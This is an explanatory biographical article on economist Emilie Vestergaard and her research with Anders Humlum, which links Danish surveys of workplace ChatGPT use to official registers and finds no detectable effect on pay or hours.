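# Emilie Vestergaard, economist and co-author with Anders Humlum

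## Her post in Copenhagen and the start of the work with Anders Humlum

Emilie Vestergaard is an economist at the University of Copenhagen. She studies how people in Denmark use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT at work, and whether the tools have changed anyone's pay, hours or job. She does her main research with Anders Humlum, a labour economist at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Since late 2023 they have surveyed tens of thousands of Danish workers about chatbots and matched the answers to official records of their jobs and earnings.

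Other economists cite her chiefly for one working paper, a study circulated before journal publication, which she wrote with Humlum. The US National Bureau of Economic Research issued it in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Humlum and Vestergaard revised it in March 2026 and retitled it *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In that version, they find no effect of chatbot use on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, with estimates precise enough to exclude an average effect above 2%.

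Emil Toft Vestergaard, who co-wrote *Disaggregated Economic Accounts* with Asger Lau Andersen and others, is a different economist from Emilie Vestergaard, according to the entry under his name in Causal Claims, an online index of economics papers.

### Title, affiliation and fields

Vestergaard's affiliation is the University of Copenhagen from her first paper with Humlum to the latest. Humlum and Vestergaard's *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), a working paper from May, lists only the university. The journal article that grew out of it, Humlum and Vestergaard's *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), appeared in PNAS that December and specifies the Department of Economics. The March 2026 paper lists the same department and includes her departmental email address.

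In September 2026, the University of Copenhagen's staff list *PhD Students* gave Vestergaard's title as PhD fellow, which in Denmark means a doctoral researcher whom the university employs. The list gave fields for many of her colleagues but not for her. Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI*, a magazine piece about the first survey, also calls her a PhD student, as does her speaker biography for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024* (2024).

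It is harder to establish how far along her doctorate is, or whether she has completed it. In June 2026, the University of Copenhagen's *PhD defences* page listed no thesis of hers, but its newest entry was dated 5 December, apparently in 2025, so the page is not a reliable record of that spring. In November 2026, the university's *Job Market Candidates 2026-2027* page listed only one person, and it was not her. That page is for doctoral students who want interviews at the ASSA meetings, the annual American conference where universities recruit new economists. It would not include someone a year from finishing or someone who already had a job, so her absence does not show that she has finished or left. The staff list may also be out of date.

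None of the papers, CVs or staff pages gives her earlier degrees, the year she began the doctorate, her supervisor's name or an account of how she and Humlum met.

The fields column is blank, so her publications are the best guide to her specialism. Economists tag their papers with JEL codes, the discipline's standard subject classification. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* carries J24 (skills and labour productivity) and O33 (the spread and consequences of new technology). The March 2026 paper keeps both and adds J23 (labour demand) and J31 (wages). These codes place her work in labour economics and the economics of technical change. The two added codes reflect a shift in the research from who uses a chatbot to what happens to jobs and pay afterwards.

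These are joint papers, and Humlum gives his own research interests as labour economics and technical change, so the codes do not distinguish her interests from his. According to her own OECD biography, she specialises in labour economics, and her research on emerging technologies includes the unequal take-up of ChatGPT and the gender gap in its use.

### The ROCKWOOL project and the Chicago grant

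According to his CV of 15 November 2023, Humlum completed a bachelor's degree in economics at Copenhagen in 2013. He then worked for a year as a research assistant in the economics department there, alongside a longer spell as an assistant at the Economic Council of the Labour Movement, a Danish think tank. He took his PhD at Princeton in 2020, held a fellowship at Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute for two years and became an assistant professor at Chicago Booth in 2022. Booth's biography of him describes research on technologies from steam engines to industrial robots and AI that uses a common method, which is to identify the firms or workers that adopted a technology and trace what happened to their employment, wages or profits. His studies with Vestergaard apply this method to chatbots.

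While still a doctoral student at Princeton, Humlum joined a Copenhagen research project as an external member. The ROCKWOOL Foundation, which is Danish and has its own social research unit, funded the project from September 2019 to August 2023. Humlum's CV gives the grant as $1.2 million and lists him as a co-recipient. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Labor Market effects of Automation, Offshoring and Multinationals*, the Copenhagen researchers were Jakob Roland Munch, a professor who works on trade and labour markets, and Morten Olsen, an associate professor who works on automation and inequality.

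The project had four parts. The first three covered whether industrial robots reduced Danish workers' employment or earnings, why labour's share of national income has fallen in many countries, and how jobs in multinational companies compare with jobs elsewhere. The fourth covered education and artificial intelligence, particularly whether schooling or retraining helps people return to work after a machine has taken over their tasks. That page does not list Vestergaard as a member of the project.

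She did, however, co-write a book on the same themes with ten others. *Omstilling på Arbejdsmarkedet* (Munch, Arnarson and colleagues, 2023) covers globalisation, automation and education in 124 pages of Danish. The ROCKWOOL Foundation's English page translates the title as *Change in the Labour Market*. The foundation's research unit published the book with the University Press of Southern Denmark. Its subject headings in the library catalogue include artificial intelligence, vocational training and mental health. It is unknown which part Vestergaard wrote, because the catalogue credits the whole book to all 11 authors. One of them, Asker Nygaard David, lists it under "Book Chapters" on his personal publications page, *Research*, which suggests that they divided the work, but he does not say who wrote which chapter.

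The ROCKWOOL grant probably paid for the book, though this is an inference. Five of the six people on the project page are among the book's authors, the subtitle matches the project's subjects, and the book came out in the year the money ended. But the project page does not mention the book, and the catalogue record does not mention the grant.

The book is also the earliest dated work with both Vestergaard's and Humlum's names on it. Humlum's CV from the same year lists Vestergaard and four other contributors to the book as co-authors: Munch, Pernille Plato, Mette Rasmussen and Bjørn Meyer. Plato and Rasmussen each had a paper under way with Humlum and Munch, one about people who retrain after losing the ability to do their old job and the other about caseworkers for the unemployed. Meyer and Humlum were writing about artificial intelligence and the pay-off to different college degrees. Rasmussen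 and Meyer both defended their theses in the Copenhagen department, and so, it seems, did Plato, under the name Pernille Plato Jørgensen. So Humlum was already writing with young economists from his old department when he began to work with Vestergaard.

The same CV lists their own project under work in progress as "The Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence (with Emilie Vestergaard)". Its grants include $85,000 for a project with almost the same name from three Chicago bodies: the Becker Friedman Institute, the Center for Applied AI and the Polsky Center for Entrepreneurship and Innovation. Humlum and Vestergaard thank all three, along with Chicago Booth, for funding in the May 2024 paper, so this money very likely paid for the first survey.

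The first survey began in November 2023, the same month as the date on the CV. By then the two must have chosen which occupations to study, rated the job tasks in each, checked the ratings with industry specialists and preregistered an experiment. They drew the sample from employment records that ran to June 2023. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so their collaboration on chatbots must have started between then and November 2023, and by the summer or early autumn of 2023 at the latest if the preparations took the usual time.

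From the start, the money came from Chicago, the ethics approval from the University of Copenhagen, and the data and fieldwork from Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. In a 2024 conference version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard thank the office's survey staff for "making this study happen". Humlum is the corresponding author, but the contributions statement in the PNAS article credits both of them with every stage, from design and fieldwork to analysis and writing. Such statements are brief and somewhat formulaic, but nothing in this one presents the doctoral student as an assistant on a professor's project. Humlum and Vestergaard are now also working on a project with the economists Evan Rose and Tian Ren.

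### Danish registers and the digital mailbox

These studies are possible partly because Denmark keeps registers, administrative records that cover the whole population. Each resident has a personal number, which Statistics Denmark can use to link tax records about a person's job to other agencies' records of their education, family or wealth. Researchers work with a scrambled version of the number and never see names.

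The main register Humlum and Vestergaard use is BFL, which has recorded the earnings, hours, occupation and industry of every job in Denmark each month since 2008. The tax authorities compile it, and Statistics Denmark makes it consistent. Humlum and Vestergaard add age and gender from the population register and assets and debts from a wealth register. Another register contains firms' annual accounts.

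None of these records shows whether someone uses a chatbot, so Vestergaard and Humlum had to ask. They could do this because every Dane has a digital mailbox to which Statistics Denmark can send a survey invitation. The second survey, in late 2024, worked roughly like this: they chose 11 occupations in which a chatbot could halve the time needed for at least one job task, drew workplaces at random from the register within each occupation, and invited the relevant workers there, 115,000 people in all. Sampling whole workplaces lets them compare employers as well as individuals.

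People received the invitation in their mailbox, followed by three reminders, two by email and one by text message. In the first survey, the letter explained how the researchers would process the data and asked for consent. Because the invitations go out by personal number, Humlum and Vestergaard can link every answer to the respondent's records. If an accountant reports in December 2024 that she uses a chatbot every day, they can follow her monthly pay from years before ChatGPT existed up to that month, and compare it with the pay of an accountant who has never tried one.

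Most surveys of AI use rely only on what people report about themselves, so this link is the main thing that sets the Danish work apart. It also helps with low response rates, a weakness the Danish surveys share with all others. In the 2024 round, about 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited gave complete and valid answers. Because the registers also cover people who did not reply, Humlum and Vestergaard could check that those who answered resembled the whole group in age, gender, experience, earnings and wealth.

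Registers do not record every difference between people who answered the survey and people who did not. Perhaps people who like chatbots also like to answer questions about them. To test this, Humlum and Vestergaard offered a randomly chosen part of the sample a larger prize for taking part. The larger prize brought in more people, some of whom would presumably have ignored the smaller one. If these reluctant participants had given different answers, the majority who did not reply might well differ too. In the first survey, they found no systematic difference. The test is a good one, but it covers only people whom a prize can persuade, and some of those invited would not have replied for any prize.

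Humlum and Vestergaard also used the survey to check the registers. The two sources agreed on the occupation of 87% of respondents, including every schoolteacher. Many of the mismatches were between neighbouring jobs, such as IT support and software development. Some of these people had probably changed jobs since June 2023. In other cases the register was likely out of date, because employers often fail to update the code when an employee moves to a new role within the firm. Outdated codes hardly matter for pay and hours, but they matter more for any claim about workers who switch occupation, since some moves will reach the register late or not at all.

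Working through Statistics Denmark also limited what Humlum and Vestergaard could do. The office does not allow payments that depend on a respondent's answers, so they could not reward people for accurate guesses about how much time ChatGPT saves, a common way for economists to encourage careful answers. They also cannot publish the data. They state in the PNAS article that the individual records stay on Statistics Denmark's research servers, and that anyone who wants to rerun the analysis has to apply there for access.

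The most consequential restriction is timing. The job register is continuously updated, but the firm accounts available for the March 2026 paper ended in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. The data can therefore show whether a workplace that took up chatbots went on to hire fewer people or pay them more, but not yet whether it sold more or became more productive.

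## The first survey, on who used ChatGPT at work

Humlum and Vestergaard ran their first survey from November 2023 to January 2024, when ChatGPT was about a year old, so it records early adoption. The free version still ran on GPT-3.5, and most users had taken up the tool on their own initiative rather than their employer's. The survey asked only about ChatGPT, which was reasonable at the time because ChatGPT had 93% of Danish visitors to the five most popular chatbots in November 2023, according to traffic estimates that Humlum and Vestergaard cite.

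They invited about 100,000 people, and about 29,000 responded. About 4,000 of these did not work in one of the 11 chosen occupations, because they had changed jobs or the register was out of date, and another 7,000 stopped partway through. That left 18,109 complete responses, or 18% of the people invited. The 29% response rate in the early drafts includes everyone who started.

### Choosing the 11 occupations

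The 11 occupations are accountants, customer service staff, financial advisers, human resources professionals, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated in their May 2024 paper that these occupations together account for 21% of Danish employment.

To choose which occupations to survey, Humlum and Vestergaard started from *GPTs are GPTs*, in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues used human raters and a GPT model to rate job tasks by their exposure to AI. A task counts as exposed if ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs for it, with no loss of quality. Humlum and Vestergaard used a GPT model in the same way to rate the detailed job duties in O\*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves, and checked the results against their own ratings of 100 random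 tasks. An occupation qualified if it had at least one exposed task, a clear definition in the Danish job codes and enough workers for statistical analysis.

Having one exposed task is an easy criterion to meet, so the 11 occupations differ a good deal in how much a chatbot could help. For each occupation, the survey covered six tasks that matched its average exposure. Teachers thought ChatGPT could halve the time for 21% of their six tasks, and financial advisers thought it could do so for 47%. Of all 66 tasks, workers rated keeping order among students as the least exposed and analysing a client's finances as the most.

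### Who had used it

In these occupations, 41% of workers had used ChatGPT for work at least once, ranging from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. The raw share among respondents was 39.9%. Humlum and Vestergaard get 41.4% when they reweight the answers to match the whole workforce in these jobs, and 40.5% when they apply a correction based on the randomised prizes, so non-response probably did not distort this result much. Fewer workers, 29%, had used it for work in the previous two weeks, and 7% had a paid subscription.

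How much time workers thought ChatGPT could save them does not explain which occupations used it most. Financial advisers saw the most potential to save time but used it least. When they expected large savings and still didn't use it, the most common reason was that their employer restricted it. Journalists thought it could halve the time for only 23% of their tasks, but they used it almost as much as marketing professionals did.

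Humlum and Vestergaard compared people within an occupation using a regression, which estimates how the likelihood of use varies with one trait while holding the others fixed. They took the traits from the 2022 registers. Each additional ten years of age was associated with a 6.8 percentage point lower likelihood of having used ChatGPT for work, after controlling for gender, experience, earnings and wealth. A worker 15 years younger than an otherwise similar colleague was about 10 percentage points more likely to have used it (0.068 × 1.5 = 0.102).

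This estimate is a correlation that describes the early users. It does not predict what would happen if a firm hired younger staff, because people aged 30 and 45 also differ in ways that no register records, such as how comfortable they are with new software or what their friends use. The comparison is also a little artificial, since someone 15 years younger seldom has the same experience and pay.

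Users had also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT arrived. This was unexpected, because earlier experiments had found that less expert workers gained most from such tools. ChatGPT cannot have caused the difference, since the earnings date from 2022, almost entirely before its release. Workers who earned twice as much were only about 1.5 percentage points more likely to use it. Young people use ChatGPT more but earn less, which hides part of the relationship. Among people of the same age and experience, the difference is nearly 6 points.

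Humlum and Vestergaard illustrate this result by equating 10 points more use with 122% higher earnings, but they mistakenly treat logarithmic units as percentages. Their coefficient implies earnings more than three times as high, so pay matters even less than their example suggests.

Humlum and Vestergaard interpret the earnings pattern as a sign that more able workers adopt ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is thin. In the supporting information, they report that years of schooling and high school grades have almost no relation to use at work. The earnings coefficient also falls by more than two-fifths among coworkers with similar tasks, so part of the pattern reflects where people work and what they do.

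### The gender gap and the 20-point figure in the drafts

Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was 14 points after controls for age, experience, earnings and wealth, and 12 among coworkers at the same workplace with similar tasks, so differences in men's and women's jobs explain only a small part of it. It was about 22 points among respondents with high school grades on record, who were mostly aged 22 to 38, so it is not confined to older workers. The only similar gap Humlum and Vestergaard found in Statistics Denmark's surveys of internet use was in downloading software between 2008 and 2011.

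Humlum and Vestergaard reported a gap of 20 points in both the May 2024 working paper and a revised draft of 9 July, which they circulated for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. PNAS received the manuscript on 24 July, accepted it on 26 November after review by two anonymous referees, and published it online on 30 December with a headline figure of 16 points.

The gap is 20 points for ever having used ChatGPT for any purpose, including at home, and 16 points for using it for work. The difference comes from this change of measure, not from a shrinking gap or a corrected error. Humlum and Vestergaard already give 13.8 points for work use with controls in the July draft's regression table, the same figure as in PNAS. The change of measure also explains why software developers lead in the drafts, where 79% have used the tool, while marketing professionals lead in the article.

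The size of the gap depends on the measure, as these results from the supporting information show. All control for personal characteristics, and the shares are unweighted.

| Measure | Share of all respondents | Gender gap | Gap as a share of average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used, for any purpose | 55% | 18 points | 33% |
| Ever used for work | 40% | 14 points | 35% |
| Used for work in the last two weeks | 27% | 12 points | 44% |
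| Has a paid subscription | 6% | 4 points | 67% |

Relative to average use, the gap between men and women is largest for the heaviest kinds of use. In percentage points it is smallest there, but only because few people of either sex use ChatGPT that much.

Humlum and Vestergaard state in a footnote to the PNAS article that they contributed equally to the work.

### What held people back

Women and men both estimated that ChatGPT could halve the time needed for about 37% of the tasks in their occupation. Women were less sure of their estimates, but this uncertainty accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 12-point gender gap in use among coworkers.

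Humlum and Vestergaard then asked people why they had no plans to use ChatGPT for tasks where they expected it to halve the time. In response, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Women mentioned training more often, and men mentioned restrictions and confidential data more often. Fewer than 9% feared being replaced or becoming dependent on the technology. In a video for Chicago Booth, Humlum concluded that workers do not seem to fear these tools. Customer service staff are a partial exception, since fear of replacement came up in 24% of their answers.

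The reasons people give may be excuses, so Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment within the survey. About 6,000 randomly chosen respondents saw their own estimates for the six tasks next to "expert" ratings, with a sentence or two of explanation for each. The ratings came from the GPT-based exercise used to select the occupations, and Humlum and Vestergaard had checked them by hand. A control group of similar size saw only a summary of their own estimates. Two weeks later, the researchers ran a follow-up survey to find out which tasks people had used ChatGPT for.

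The analysis allows for the fact that the ratings were bigger news to some people than to others:

outcome = β₀ + β₁D + β₂T + β₃(T × D)

Here T is 1 for people who saw the expert ratings and 0 for the control group. D is the gap between a worker's estimate and the experts', averaged over the six tasks. D is −1 for someone who dismissed all six tasks when the experts rated all six as exposed. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more the information affected people whose estimates had been further from the experts'.

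For beliefs, β₃ was −0.149, meaning the information closed about 15% of the gap. More than half of this effect remained after two weeks. The estimates for plans to use ChatGPT (−0.014) and actual use in the next two weeks (0.015) were both indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate for actual use was in the wrong direction. Women's beliefs moved more than twice as much as men's at first, and women became slightly more likely to plan to use the tool, but they did not use it more.

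This result rules out a large response to the information, but not a response of the size one would expect. In the control group, a one-unit difference in D went with a difference of only about 10 points in the share of the tasks people later used ChatGPT for. The experiment moved beliefs by a small fraction of a unit, so on that pattern use should have risen by about 1 to 1.5 points, and the margin of error was nearly 4 points. Humlum and Vestergaard similarly note that the estimated effect on people's plans is compatible with the one the ordinary correlation predicts.

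It is still fair to conclude that ignorance of the time savings was not the main obstacle for most people. This fits with what workers said about restrictions and training, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two because it randomised only information, not training or the lifting of employer bans. Habit, distrust of the ratings or a sense that the savings were not worth the trouble could also explain the result. Humlum and Vestergaard allow for such causes in the PNAS article, where they attribute the result to "these or other frictions". In the July draft, they also acknowledge that some restrictions may be sensible, particularly where staff handle sensitive material.

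The need for training is the harder of the two reasons to interpret, because ChatGPT requires little technical skill. Among people who had never used it, 51% gave this reason. The share was much lower among those who had tried it, so some of the answers may simply reflect reluctance to start. When offered an information sheet on using ChatGPT in their own job, 55% of respondents signed up, but only 18% opened it. Men were more likely than women to sign up, and Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that introductory material alone would probably not close the gender gap.

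Later evidence also raises doubts about training. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and 2026. Workers whose employers encouraged AI use or provided the tools were much more likely to use AI, but training did not predict use. This suggests that encouragement and access matter more than training, though it is also a correlation, and a short course may differ from the help that Danish workers had in mind.

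### The gender gap since 2023

The gender gap also appears elsewhere in Europe. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them from the first half of 2024. He found that 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used generative AI at work. Most of the difference came from the 20% of workers in the most exposed occupations, where men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupation. In other occupations, the gap was small and statistically uncertain. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed exposed occupations, where the gap is widest, so their 16-point figure does not describe the whole workforce.

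Overall use has grown so much that the gap is easier to compare over time in relative terms. Men's rate of work use was roughly 50% above women's in the Danish survey and 42% above in Henseke's data. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), which covers frequent use only, men's rate at work was 44% above women's in 2023 but only 17% above in 2024, although the gap in personal use widened in percentage points. These surveys cover different populations and ask different questions, so the decline is only approximate.

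The largest collection of evidence, a synthesis of 76 sources by Katelyn Cranney, Solène Delecourt and Rembrand Koning, suggests that the gender gap in generative AI use narrowed and then stopped narrowing. Ethier (2026) describes it in *Harvard Research*. Across all the studies with figures for both sexes, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, a relative gap of 22%. Since early 2025, the gap has stayed at about 16%. Henseke is more optimistic. Bick and colleagues found much smaller gender differences by late 2025, which Henseke cites as a sign that women may simply have started later. Employers may also have helped to narrow the gap, since Humlum and Vestergaard found in their second survey that demographic gaps were smaller where firms encouraged chatbot use.

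Counting users may hide part of the remaining difference between women and men. Cranney, Delecourt and Koning also examined traffic to the ten most visited AI sites and found that women spend less time there than men, with a widening gap for the most advanced products. In the first year of the Danish survey, the relative gap was likewise largest for paid subscriptions.

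## The second survey and the finding on pay and hours

When Humlum and Vestergaard ran their first survey, many employers restricted ChatGPT. In the second survey, a year later in November and December 2024, 43% of workers in the 11 occupations said their employer encouraged them to use AI chatbots, another 21% said they were allowed to, and only 6% said it was banned.

About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the new survey. It covered all AI chatbots, including those built for a single company, though about 80% of chatbot users still used ChatGPT. It included new questions about employers' policies, company chatbots, training, the time people saved and the tasks they had taken on. In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard reported that 49% of respondents had used ChatGPT for work, up from about 40% a year earlier, and that the gender gap had narrowed from 16 to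 12 percentage points.

### Employer initiatives, time savings and new tasks

The table shows how use and reported benefits vary with what the employer does, after Humlum and Vestergaard adjust for occupation, age, gender and experience. Some of the figures are sums of their regression coefficients.

| Employer initiative | Have used a chatbot at work (all workers) | Use one daily (all workers) | Save over an hour per day of use (users only) | Have new tasks (users only) |
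|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| Training only | 69% | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 93% | 28% | 19% | 18% |

Many people use chatbots even where the employer has none of the three initiatives, but daily use is four times as common where all three are in place. Of the single initiatives, encouragement is associated with by far the most daily use, although it costs an employer almost nothing. Training is associated with many more people using chatbots, but barely more using them daily.

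These are correlations, and employers may encourage chatbots where staff already find them useful. Firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so similar firms differed in whether they encouraged chatbots. But people who like chatbots may also be quicker to say that their employer encourages them. To check this, Humlum and Vestergaard replaced each worker's answer about encouragement with coworkers' answers. The link between encouragement and use rose from 36 to 73 percentage points, while the link with saving time fell from 10 points to 5 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that encouragement increases chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes chatbots more useful.

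The 19% in the table is a share of chatbot users, and this group saves the hour only on days when they use a chatbot. The figure is easy to misread, and Humlum and Vestergaard themselves call the group "one in five workers" in their plain-language summary.

Among all users, 76% said chatbots saved them time. To estimate the share of working hours saved, the researchers assigned a number of minutes to each answer and averaged the minutes over all working days, including days without chatbot use. For example, someone who uses a chatbot once a week and saves 15 to 60 minutes each time counts as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. The estimated average for users is 3.0%, but it varies by occupation, from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot at work, so the average for all respondents would be roughly 1.8% if non-users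 saved nothing.

Experiments with chatbots have often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the difference partly to the jobs in those experiments, which suit chatbots unusually well, and partly to how rarely people use the tools. The typical user uses a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and saves 6% to 7% of working hours on those days. Many users also lack the employer support that participants in experiments usually have.

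In the 2025 version, chatbots had also created new tasks for 8.4% of all workers, including some who had never used one. About four in ten of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as a first draft of an advertisement. About a third involved checking AI output or enforcing rules, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into how a workplace runs. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, 10% reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

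Humlum and Vestergaard also report that 85% of users who saved time used it for other job tasks. But the survey question was about what people expected to do if a chatbot saved them time, so this figure is weaker evidence of what they actually did.

### Comparing the change in pay

Users say they save time. To test whether this affects what they earn, Humlum and Vestergaard use difference-in-differences, which compares how much pay changed for users and for non-users. Comparing only their current pay would not show this, because users already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

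Suppose that workers who have used a chatbot for work (adopters) earned 40,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT and 42,000 two years later, while non-adopters went from 38,000 to 39,900. Adopters earned more at both dates, but both groups gained 5%, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. If adopters had reached 42,800 kroner, a gain of 7%, the estimate would be about 2%.

The month-by-month version of the model is roughly:

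log(earnings)ᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + βₜAᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here i is a worker and t a month. The term αᵢ captures whatever is constant about that worker, such as lasting differences in ability. Xᵢ stands for occupation, age, gender and experience, and λₜ allows their influence on pay to change each month. Aᵢ is 1 for adopters and 0 for the comparison group, and εᵢₜ is everything the model doesn't explain. The coefficient of interest, βₜ, measures how much the pay gap between the groups has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

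The method assumes that without chatbots, the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but the registers show that it was nearly true before ChatGPT. Adopters' pay was already growing slightly faster from January 2021, so Humlum and Vestergaard subtract a separate trend for adopters in their main estimates.

They also worry that adopters might have done better or worse than other workers after November 2022 for reasons unrelated to chatbots. As a check, they ignore whether each worker chose to use chatbots and compare workers whose employers encourage them with everyone else. Encouraged workers are 36 percentage points more likely to have used a chatbot, but their pay followed the same path as other workers' pay. An employer's policy is less likely than a worker's own decision to depend on that worker's career prospects, though well-run firms may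 both encourage chatbots and pay better over time.

Even if the two groups were perfectly comparable, difference-in-differences would miss an effect that changed both groups' pay equally. The evidence against such an effect is indirect. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed stable, and 99.5% of non-adopters said chatbots had not affected their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge people may struggle to judge what they would otherwise have earned.

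### No detectable effect through December 2024

Adopters whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. Adopters without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT and did not change measurably afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on total earnings, hourly wages, recorded hours or the chance of having a job.

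The result is the same for daily chatbot users, people who save more than an hour per day of use, people with new AI-related tasks and people who had already adopted ChatGPT by the first survey. There is no statistically significant effect on earnings in any single occupation either, but the margins of error there are much wider, and the estimates in the 2025 version could generally rule out only effects above 6%. Consistent with the register data, 97.7% of adopters said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

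The finding on hours covers only hours recorded in the register. If a salaried employee finishes a report early and goes home, the shorter day would probably not appear there.

### Why the limit moved from 1% to 2%

In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 1%. In the March 2026 version, the limit is 2%. They do not explain the change, which probably comes from the redesign of the analysis.

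In 2025, Vestergaard and Humlum estimated one average effect for the period from ChatGPT's release to June 2024 and compared adopters with all non-adopters. In 2026, they extended the data to December 2024 but estimated a separate effect for each year. They also dropped non-adopters whose employers encouraged chatbot use from the comparison group, since chatbots might have affected those workers too. Shorter periods and a smaller comparison group usually make estimates less precise. The estimates stayed close to zero, so the looser limit is not a sign that an effect had begun to appear.

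The 2% limit also depends on the correction for adopters' pay already growing faster. If chatbots raised pay gradually, some of the rise would look like a continuation of the old trend, and the model would subtract it. Humlum and Vestergaard make this point about their estimates of job switching, but it applies to pay too. Their month-by-month estimates, which do not subtract the trend, rule out only effects above 3%.

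### How much of the time saved reached pay

"Pass-through" is the share of a productivity gain that ends up in a worker's pay. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated it at 3% to 7%, with the higher figure for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use. Someone who earns 40,000 kroner a month and saves 3% of their hours would therefore get 36 to 84 kroner more a month, compared with 1,200 kroner if the whole gain reached their pay.

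The estimate comes from workers' own reports rather than the registers. The researchers asked people whether chatbots had changed their earnings and by how much, then measured how the answers rose with the time people said they saved. Because 97% of workers reported no change in pay, the estimate depends on the few who reported one. In a footnote, the researchers advise caution about the exact rates because the register data are not precise enough to confirm them.

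The March 2026 version omits the 3% to 7% figure, which is best treated as a rough estimate from the earlier version. The new abstract also no longer mentions weak pass-through, but Humlum and Vestergaard still note that the pay effects workers perceive are about a tenth of the time savings they report. These perceived effects average between 0% and 0.5%, depending on occupation and employer.

The null result excludes a 3% rise in pay, which is what users would get if they saved 3% of their hours and all of that saving reached their pay. A 3% rise is above both the 1% and the 2% limits. But workers may receive only part of the gain. The 2025 version cites Swedish research in which 26% of gains specific to a worker reached that worker's pay. At that rate, a 3% saving would raise pay by about 0.8%, too little for either version of the study to detect. Users may also overestimate the time they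 save. If the true saving were 2%, pay would rise by at most 2%, which is right at the 2026 limit.

The result is therefore strong evidence against large average effects on users' pay, such as a raise matching the 15% productivity gains found in experiments. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots had no effect, because workers' usual share of a small productivity gain would raise their pay by too little to detect.

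Humlum and Vestergaard still find it puzzling that the heaviest users gained nothing measurable. In a competitive labour market, people who become more productive by their own efforts should be able to get more pay, if necessary from another employer. One possible explanation is that chatbots make work easier or more pleasant, and workers accept this in place of a raise. In the 2025 version, they also suggest that people who use chatbots without their employer's support are poorly placed to bargain over the results.

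### Self-reported use, early tools and Danish wages

Chatbot use, unlike pay, is self-reported. If some people misreport it, the groups counted as adopters and non-adopters become more alike, and any effect looks smaller. The broad definition of an adopter, anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work, adds to this problem. The second survey did not ask when people started, so someone who first tried one in October 2024 counts as an adopter for the whole period. Humlum and Vestergaard respond with separate results for daily users and early adopters, who also show no effect. This response is reasonable, though logs of actual use would be better evidence.

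The age of the tools is a more serious limitation. The data end in December 2024, and Humlum and Vestergaard's theoretical model assumes that a chatbot contributes only when a worker prompts it. They reply that the estimates show no upward trend over two years, so the null result does not simply come from measuring a few months too early. This is persuasive for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it provides little evidence about later systems that do more of a job by themselves. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge in their summary that productivity gains may yet reach pay.

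Another objection is that Danish pay may be too rigid to respond. Collective agreements cover 81% of Danish workers, but many of them leave the wage to the employer and employee. By Humlum and Vestergaard's count, 59% of covered workers in the 11 occupations have their pay set entirely within the firm. The figure is nearly 100% for software developers and 4% for teachers, whose pay depends mainly on central agreements. If rigid pay explained the null result, developers should have gained more than teachers, but there is no systematic difference between them.

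Individual pay also changes a great deal in Denmark. Among similar workers, changes in earnings since November 2022 had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. The comparison between occupations is imprecise, however, and most workers negotiate pay only once a year, so someone who started using chatbots in 2024 may have negotiated once or not at all since then.

### Press coverage and public statements

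The first version of the finding spread quickly. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted Humlum and Vestergaard's abstract in April 2025. In May, the data and statistics site FlowingData (2025) reprinted part of a report by Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica. Edwards accurately described the 11 occupations, the null result and the 1% limit. The AI news site The Decoder said in *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages* that the findings challenged expectations of sweeping change but that the study's methods left some questions open.

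Other coverage applied the result too broadly. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why AI Isn’t Boosting the Economy*, a podcast from Humlum's business school, the introduction said his research documented AI's "paltry effects" on "company earnings and economic growth". The study measured workers' earnings, but not company earnings or economic growth.

Humlum was the guest on that podcast, and the summary of the 2026 version quotes him as saying that the changes at work "have not yet surfaced in workers' paychecks". These statements are his alone. Vestergaard's position on the findings is clearest in the papers she wrote with him, and the emphasis of those papers has shifted. In 2025, they wrote that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". In 2026, they argued that the transformation had begun inside workplaces but had not yet reached pay or hours.

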